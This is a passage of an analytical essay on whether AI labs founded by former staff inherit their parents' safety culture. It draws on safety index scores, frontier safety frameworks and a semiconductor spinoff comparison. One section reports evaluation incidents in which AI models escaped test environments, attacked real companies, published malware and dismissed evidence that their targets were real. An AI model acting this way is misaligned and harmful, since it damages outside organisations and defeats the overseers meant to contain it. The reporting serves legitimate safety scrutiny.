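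Many of the alumni companies work on robotics, search or education and have little reason to publish a policy on dangerous AI, so the table covers seven that set out to build advanced AI, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four labs with other origins. One of the newest is Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. AI Tech Connect reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

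| Company | Where it came from | Published safety practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google Brain, universities, other industries | Framework | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Universities; Google bought it in 2014 | Framework | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Framework, the most detailed of the nine | 2.66 |
| xAI | OpenAI (Musk, Kosic), DeepMind (Babuschkin and others), Google, Microsoft | Framework, but nobody with clear authority to apply it | 0.65 |
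| Mistral | DeepMind (Mensch), Meta (Lample, Lacroix) | No framework | 0.33 |
| Inflection | DeepMind (Suleyman, Simonyan) | Frontier safety policy, 2023 | Not graded |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI (Sutskever, Levy) | Launch statement making safe superintelligence its only product | Not graded |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI (Murati and others), Anthropic (Schulman) | Launch statement promising to prevent misuse and share safety research | Not graded |
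| Ineffable Intelligence | DeepMind (Silver) | AI Tech Connect lists AI safety as part of its focus | Not graded |
| Meta | Its own lab, opened in 2013 | Framework | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | No framework | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an internet retailer | No framework | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | No framework | 0.47 |

OpenAI's spinoffs took different positions on safety from the start. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Thinking Machines promised to prevent misuse while giving its users as much freedom as possible. Launch statements are easy to write, and both companies were trying to attract staff and investors, so the statements may not reflect what the founders believed. Still, if the founders had all absorbed the same attitude to safety at OpenAI, we might expect their statements to be more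 alike.

Staff also move between the spinoffs and back to their parents. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic before helping to found Thinking Machines. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a wave of departures from Thinking Machines, and two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Pasricha, in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, found that many leading staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had worked at Google. Meta, included here as an unrelated lab, hired a group of OpenAI researchers in 2025.

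### What the AI Safety Index measures

The institute publishes the index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports and test results, and send each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the experts' grades within each area, and then averages the six areas to get a company's score.

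Most of this evidence concerns what companies have written, but some concerns their actions. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticizing it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. The institute also can't verify what companies report, or easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

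The institute belongs to the same community that influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn later led Anthropic's first funding round. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, so there is no reason to suspect favoritism. But it also chose the indicators, one of which is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A lab whose founders come from this community probably understands better than DeepSeek does what the institute is looking for.

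### Do labs that share a parent score alike?

Only three of the offspring in the table have scores: Anthropic (2.66), xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). Anthropic and xAI share OpenAI as a parent, and their scores differ by 2.01. xAI and Mistral share DeepMind, and their scores differ by 0.32. The average gap is 1.17. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so there are 34 others to compare with these two.

| Relationship | Pairs and gaps | Average gap |
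|---|---|---|
| Shared parent | Anthropic–xAI 2.01, xAI–Mistral 0.32 | 1.17 |
| Parent and offspring | OpenAI–Anthropic 0.38, OpenAI–xAI 1.63, DeepMind–xAI 1.36, DeepMind–Mistral 1.68, Meta–Mistral 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Neither | The other 29 pairs, with gaps totaling 27.47 | 0.95 |

Labs that share a parent were therefore slightly less alike than unrelated labs, the opposite of what we would expect if labs inherited traits from their parents. This comparison counts only founders who left the parent in 2020 or later. If we instead treated Google as one company and counted any founder who had ever worked there, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral would all share a parent. The gaps between the six pairs of these labs (0.38, 1.63, 1.95, 2.01, 2.33 and 0.32) average 1.44, compared with 0.91 for the other 30 pairs.

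These averages can neither prove nor disprove inheritance. Under the stricter rule, both pairs include xAI, whose score lies between those of Anthropic and Mistral. The two gaps therefore add up to the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which is 2.33. This means the average depends only on the scores of Anthropic and Mistral, which don't share a parent under this rule. If xAI had matched Anthropic exactly, its gaps would have been 0 and 2.33, and the average would still have been 1.17.

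The scores also change too quickly to reflect something fixed at founding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 and xAI 1.17, a gap of 1.50. Seven months later the gap was 2.01. This may partly be because xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire in 2026, though it had for the previous editions. The institute had also added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and reviewers severely criticized xAI over sexual images of minors that people had made with its Grok model.

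Whether a company answered the questionnaire predicts its score better than its parentage does. The five companies that responded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) average 1.83, and the four that did not average 0.58. Answers give reviewers more to credit, and responding is itself one of the indicators. Companies with more to report are presumably also more willing to respond. A score depends heavily on how a company deals with outsiders who ask about safety, which may have little to do with how its engineers behave in their ordinary work.

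OpenAI and Anthropic closely resemble each other. They have similar total scores and are the only two of the nine companies that have published a whistleblower policy. But in mid-2025, more than four years after Anthropic's founding, only OpenAI had published one, so Anthropic's founders can't have brought the published policy with them. Whatever made these two companies alike did not have the same effect on xAI, which scored below both in all six areas.

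xAI also suggests that a founder can fear advanced AI without building the routines that others with the same fear consider necessary. Elon Musk had this fear before OpenAI existed, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls SpaceXAI. Musk had been OpenAI's co-chair rather than one of its researchers, and he left its board in 2018, so he had less chance than Anthropic's founders to learn how the lab handled a risky release.

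Another problem with testing inheritance by comparing one parent's spinoffs is that founders may mainly change what they objected to. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders on safety, whereas Musk has long complained that OpenAI became closed and profit-seeking, and has accused its models of political bias. Their companies could therefore differ sharply even if both had inherited a great deal. Sutskever and Murati also left more than three years after Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI had changed by then.

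The sample is also unrepresentative. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* lists 51 well-funded companies founded by former employees of the leading labs as of September 2026. The institute grades mainly those with the most capable public models. A company that had inherited enough caution to release nothing would not qualify, so the index is likely to miss the spinoffs that a cautious culture affected most.

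According to the institute's index, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defense contracts. The companies still differ, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But six companies with different parents moved in the same direction within about two years, and government demand explains that better than inheritance from their parents does.

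Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a similar shift in the labs' voluntary commitments. Meta again moved in the same direction as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### When security tests reached real companies

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. In the following months, several companies it had graded disclosed kinds of failures that their published documents would not have revealed.

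On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and then gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases among about 141,000 test runs in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. Meta confirmed an incident in early August, and Google's became public on September 18.

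In the Anthropic tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and some models attacked real targets. The security firm Irregular built the tests. Meta's incident also happened in an evaluation by Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks to admit* (2026), and so did Google's.

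Google gave more detail than Meta about what its model did. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its testing partner for the internet connection. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had got into three websites with passwords it had guessed or found online, and had stopped each time when it recognized that it had reached a real company. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) adds that Irregular traced the Google case to the same issue that had affected other labs.

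Anthropic has published much more, and it has changed its mind. In July it considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

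The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. To test that explanation, researchers restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### What similar failures imply

Anthropic descends from OpenAI, Google DeepMind descends from neither, and Meta built its lab inside an existing company. The three can't have inherited their common failure from a single parent company. The simplest explanation for the timing is their shared supplier, which made a mistake in its test environments that affected several of its customers.

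Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached the internet but not why they attacked what they found there. It also doesn't explain the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, or an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5.

Similar training is another plausible cause. The large labs all use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained this way may keep trying when it ought to stop. Anthropic searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks did not seem to reward the habit directly. More alignment training reduced it. Labs share training methods through papers and hiring as well as through founders.

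The models' behavior is also a poor guide to the culture of the company that built them. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time, though the same company, with the same founders, had trained all three. Google's report that Gemini stopped all three times sounds better than Anthropic's record, but those stops could have been partly luck. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped when it recognized a real target, but it continued the attack in most of the trials when researchers reran that case.

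The companies' conduct is more revealing. Anthropic admits that neither it nor Irregular checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the tests as they ran, even though single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January but became known only in August. Google's happened in May, and Irregular says it notified the affected labs in late July. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had scored 2.66, 2.01 and 1.32 on the index, but a higher score did not prevent the failure. The index gives companies credit for outside testing, but the harm in these cases began during outside tests.

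Labs that disclosed no such incidents did not necessarily behave better. To find one, a lab has to run difficult security tests, keep the transcripts and search them thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant transcripts, and the company later scanned about 481 million to check for more. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have disclosed no incidents, which could mean that they had none, did not look, or chose not to publish what they found.

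How a company responds after a failure is probably the best evidence of safety culture in this episode. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own reports within ten days of each other. Anthropic then released the transcript of its worst case and agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, question its employees about confidential matters. Anthropic's founders may have kept this habit from OpenAI, but the more immediate reason for the review, according to Anthropic, is that it had just read OpenAI's report.

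## How written safety frameworks spread among AI labs

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to trace than most of a lab's practices, because labs publish them with dates and version numbers. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, published its framework three months before OpenAI published a similar one, which suggests that the founders did not bring theirs from OpenAI.

### From a dangerous capability to a required safeguard

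A framework consists mainly of if-then promises. The lab names a way a model could cause great harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the usual precautions are no longer enough, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must add stronger safeguards before continuing. These usually include better protection of the model's weights against theft and measures to stop customers from misusing the model.

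OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, say, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without human help.

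If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI has to protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. A Critical model could be dangerous even inside the company, so it needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

Astra was the first model to test this promise. In August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company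 paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

So the framework affected what OpenAI did, and following it was expensive. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran the initial tests itself, and the 2025 version left the Critical safeguards for later. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The system also depends on OpenAI judging its models correctly. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

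### Who published first

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only these three had already done so. Four more companies later made the same promise. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

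Inheritance can't explain this order. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before it had a framework to pass on, and OpenAI could not inherit one from a company that its own employees had founded. The founders of Mistral and Inflection who came from DeepMind also left before DeepMind had one. Both companies made the Seoul promise, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among the signatories that had not published a framework. (METR evidently did not count the policy that Inflection published in 2023.)

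Anthropic's founders may have brought with them the belief that a lab should sometimes hold a model back, from their work on GPT-2's staged release. But OpenAI decided how to release GPT-2 after building it, whereas a safety framework commits a lab in advance to particular thresholds and tests.

### Copying, or a common source?

Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar standards, and points out that OpenAI and DeepMind did so within a few months. The company has an interest in this account, which supports Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument. The order of publication shows only that OpenAI could have copied Anthropic, since OpenAI might already have been working on its own framework in September 2023.

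The frameworks also have a common source in METR, the evaluator that later worked inside Anthropic, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a first-hand account of working with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea. Other labs may therefore have heard of it before Anthropic published anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about the company's legal duties, traces its approach back to METR's proposal and does not mention Anthropic's policy in that passage.

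METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. One could therefore trace the idea to former OpenAI staff, but it would have returned to OpenAI from outside, which is still diffusion. An OpenAI draft dated summer 2023 would help show whether the company was responding to Anthropic or to METR.

The evidence of copying is much better for later versions. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are adequate. When OpenAI adopted reports with almost the same names in April 2025, it acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic in a footnote. In the next footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track. OpenAI was thus learning from both its own spinoff and an unrelated company.

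The two companies also made a similar change to their rules on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating this ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a reason for more testing. Six months later OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the dangers it tracks most closely to a list of those needing more research. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or both may have found the danger hard to define.

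METR remains a link between the two companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, named METR as one of four outside organizations that would evaluate the company's models and safeguards. If the two companies' practices become more alike from now on, they may be responding to the same evaluator.

### What the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine points.

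| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
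| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six frameworks include all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. xAI's includes six. By this measure, Anthropic's framework is more like that of G42, an unrelated company, than that of xAI, another OpenAI offshoot. But the count is crude, because two labs can both have a threshold and set it at very different levels.

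Some of the thresholds are similar even in wording. Anthropic's 2025 weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons. OpenAI describes giving a "novice" with a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. Microsoft refers to a medium-skilled person with a scientific or technical education.

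The labs disagree more about which dangers belong in a framework. Google DeepMind's third version covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, focuses on more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Unlike most of the others, xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores.

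### Promises that became weaker

METR's comparison used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that unconditional promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, and where they go beyond its own plans, they roughly match what it used to promise. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied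 to more uses. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat, probably with security at about the fourth level of a scale devised by the research organization RAND.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model it calls "highly capable", such as one that could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would be under most pressure to continue. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider"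 a pause. It did delay pretraining in November 2026, so it may wait even without a firm promise.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards, and RAND calls its fifth security level "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it would also have applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the stronger promise.

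The new policy also adds requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But the research group fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, in which case weaker promises could spread from lab to lab in the same way as stronger ones.

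Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, though it judged the risk minimal. Its next security standard had previously been required to stop sophisticated insiders, except those working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic removed that requirement, and it put the standard into effect the same month.

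OpenAI's 2025 revision drew a different complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a rationalist forum, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The critique did find the new structure more sensible, and it welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

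### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Governments have since turned parts of this voluntary practice into rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which must cover how they use thresholds to identify catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic also cites New York's RAISE Act, and regards encouraging such laws as one of its policy's original goals.

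On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments about how they organize safety work. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. If they meet the deadline, six companies with different origins will have these arrangements at the start of 2027, regardless of what their founders learned from earlier employers.

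OpenAI has separate documents for its legal duties and its own safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework, and describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory.

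OpenAI's legal document mainly describes its work in terms that regulators use, so a reader who had only that document might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had become far more worried within about a year. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate documents, and its own policy does not adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law requires a lab to publish a framework whether its founders fear human extinction or think the danger is exaggerated. Anthropic's 2023 policy is better evidence of belief because no such law existed then.

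The law also makes a lab's conduct harder to interpret. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it was following its own Preparedness Framework. But California already required OpenAI to comply with its published legal framework, whose highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. Legal risk may therefore explain some of OpenAI's caution.

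## Where the semiconductor comparison holds and where it fails

Among the chip makers, National Semiconductor's split from Fairchild is the closest to Anthropic's split from OpenAI. Both times, senior people who were unhappy with those in charge took a practice they had helped create to a direct competitor. OpenAI's founding has no close counterpart among the chip makers, because most of its founders had never worked for the company they were reacting against.

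| Case | Who left | What they disputed | What they kept | What they changed | Evidence of inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild, from Shockley | Eight scientists and engineers | Shockley's treatment of staff, the four-layer diode | Silicon technology | Style of management | Strong for technology |
| Intel, from Fairchild | Former general manager, head of research | Hiring a chief executive from outside, perhaps delays with MOS | Informal manners | Moved research into the factory | Good, mainly for the reversal |
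| National, from Fairchild | General manager, production managers | An owner from another industry, few stock options | Overseas assembly, low prices | Options for all staff | Strong for assembly |
| AMD, from Fairchild | Director of marketing and seven others | New management | Knowledge of customers | Improved other firms' designs | Weak |
| Silicon Valley law firms | Associates and partners | Rarely recorded | The parent's record on women partners | Former partners changed more than former associates | A pattern across firms, but only 18 promotions |
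| OpenAI, from Google | One Google Brain researcher, plus founders from elsewhere | Google's control of advanced AI | Little that was specific to Google | No corporate owner | Weak |
| Anthropic, from OpenAI | Two vice presidents, senior researchers, policy director | The leaders' sincerity, decisions on safety and releases | Training methods, the case for working at the frontier | Who controls the company | Good for methods, weak for attitudes to safety |

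Inheritance is easiest to show for technical practices. Researchers can usually find out when a firm began assembling transistors overseas, and Motorola's choice to automate instead shows that overseas assembly was not yet standard. It is much harder to find out when a belief about risk began or which rivals lacked it.

### Three predictions for AI labs

If the older findings apply to AI, senior founders should change what they disputed at the parent company and keep most of the rest. Anthropic fits this well, since its founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders and mainly changed who controls the company. But most of what we know about the dispute comes from interviews Amodei gave after the founders designed Anthropic, and people may remember objecting most to whatever they later changed. A resignation letter from 2020 would be better evidence. The prediction hardly applies to OpenAI, since Sutskever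 is not known to have quarreled with Google before leaving.

Firms with several parents should have more conflict, because their founders bring different ideas about how to run a company. OpenAI, whose founders came from Google, Facebook, universities and companies outside AI, has had plenty. Musk left its board in 2018 after a struggle for control, Amodei's group left at the end of 2020, and the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a "steady exodus" of well-known people in 2026, the year Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Anthropic's seven founders all came from one parent, OpenAI. In November 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) still listed all seven as the members of the company that would hold their special voting share.

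But OpenAI's known quarrels were about power, money and trust, and nothing suggests that habits from Google clashed with habits from Facebook. Anthropic's founders had also chosen one another after years of working together. Most of Thinking Machines' founders came from OpenAI, yet two of them went back within a year of its launch. Fortune reported that at least two more researchers were leaving that same week, one for OpenAI. Phillips also measured failure in law firms, and OpenAI has so far not failed.

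The third prediction, that losing senior people weakens the parent, looks wrong for OpenAI. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). By August its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was above $40 billion, about double what it was at the end of 2025. That figure comes from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report, which 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) relays.

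OpenAI has lost ground relative to its offspring, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported around the start of June that Anthropic had passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also put Anthropic ahead and attributed its lead largely to an early focus on business customers, but said the lead might not last. OpenAI might have won many of those customers if Amodei's group had stayed. The law firms competed for a limited number of local clients, but demand for AI has grown so quickly that a parent can lose customers to its offspring and still double its revenue.

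### Safety practices can cost the firm

National kept the savings from assembling transistors cheaply. But a lab that turns down a customer or delays a model bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. We would therefore expect competition to preserve cheap assembly but discourage such caution, whatever the founders believed.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of such a cost. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told all federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic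 and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says customers may delay or abandon purchases.

The law firms give some reason to think that practices tied to values can persist anyway. Spinoffs seem to have copied their parent firms' treatment of women even when that meant passing over able lawyers. But most of the harm fell on the women, so a firm could continue the practice with little loss to itself. It is harder to explain why a practice would persist when it harms the firm itself.

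Caution can also benefit a company. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some top engineers, and cites Jan Leike, who criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left. Anthropic also became the most valuable AI start-up within about four months of the order to federal agencies, so it could clearly afford the refusal. If competition influences which practices survive, the most vulnerable are those that cost money and nobody outside the lab would notice, such as having people read long test transcripts.

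### Few labs and many new employees

Klepper could compare 91 chip spinoffs, whereas the AI Safety Index grades only three companies whose founders came from other labs. Three is too few for statistics, but a single pair of companies can still be informative if the records are good. For example, the evidence that National took overseas assembly from Fairchild comes from one pair.

Growth is a more serious problem. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026), so at least 82 percent of them had joined within the previous 21 months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). His figure is not company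 data, but it is plausible, because if headcount grew at a steady percentage rate and nobody left, half of the staff would have arrived in about the last eight months.

OpenAI has grown quickly too. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026).

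A new employee at a company of fifty people can learn how things work from the founders, but at Anthropic now, most would learn from colleagues who are fairly new themselves. The founders' ideas may still survive. Most of the Stanford firms kept their blueprint while a founder still ran them, and Amodei still runs Anthropic. But a company's structure can outlast the convictions behind it, so the Stanford firms are better evidence that Anthropic's rules will last than that its new staff share the founders' worries.

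The new staff are also less likely to be beginners. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring and that its hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgment. If people are easiest to influence early in their careers, experienced recruits will bring more habits from earlier employers and pick up fewer at Anthropic.

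Chip makers also had no equivalent of AI agents. By August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic says its models increasingly carry out its safety research, and warns investors that misaligned models could undermine it. How carefully the company works therefore depends partly on how its models are trained and how closely people check their output. Neither depends much on where the founders used to work, except through their decisions about how much checking to pay for.

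### Researchers keep moving between labs

The best recent figures on movement between labs come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25 percent of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these jobs for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

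These ratios reflect growth as well as loyalty. If two labs each lose five researchers in a year, but one hires 110 people and the other hires ten, their ratios are 22 and 2. Zeki also relies on public information and leaves out managers and executives, who probably have the most influence on how a lab handles risk.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Of Anthropic's employees hired at least two years earlier, 80 percent had stayed for two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. But SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, and did not say how many moves it had counted. Anthropic had also been a small company two years earlier, so its retention rate is based on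 relatively few people.

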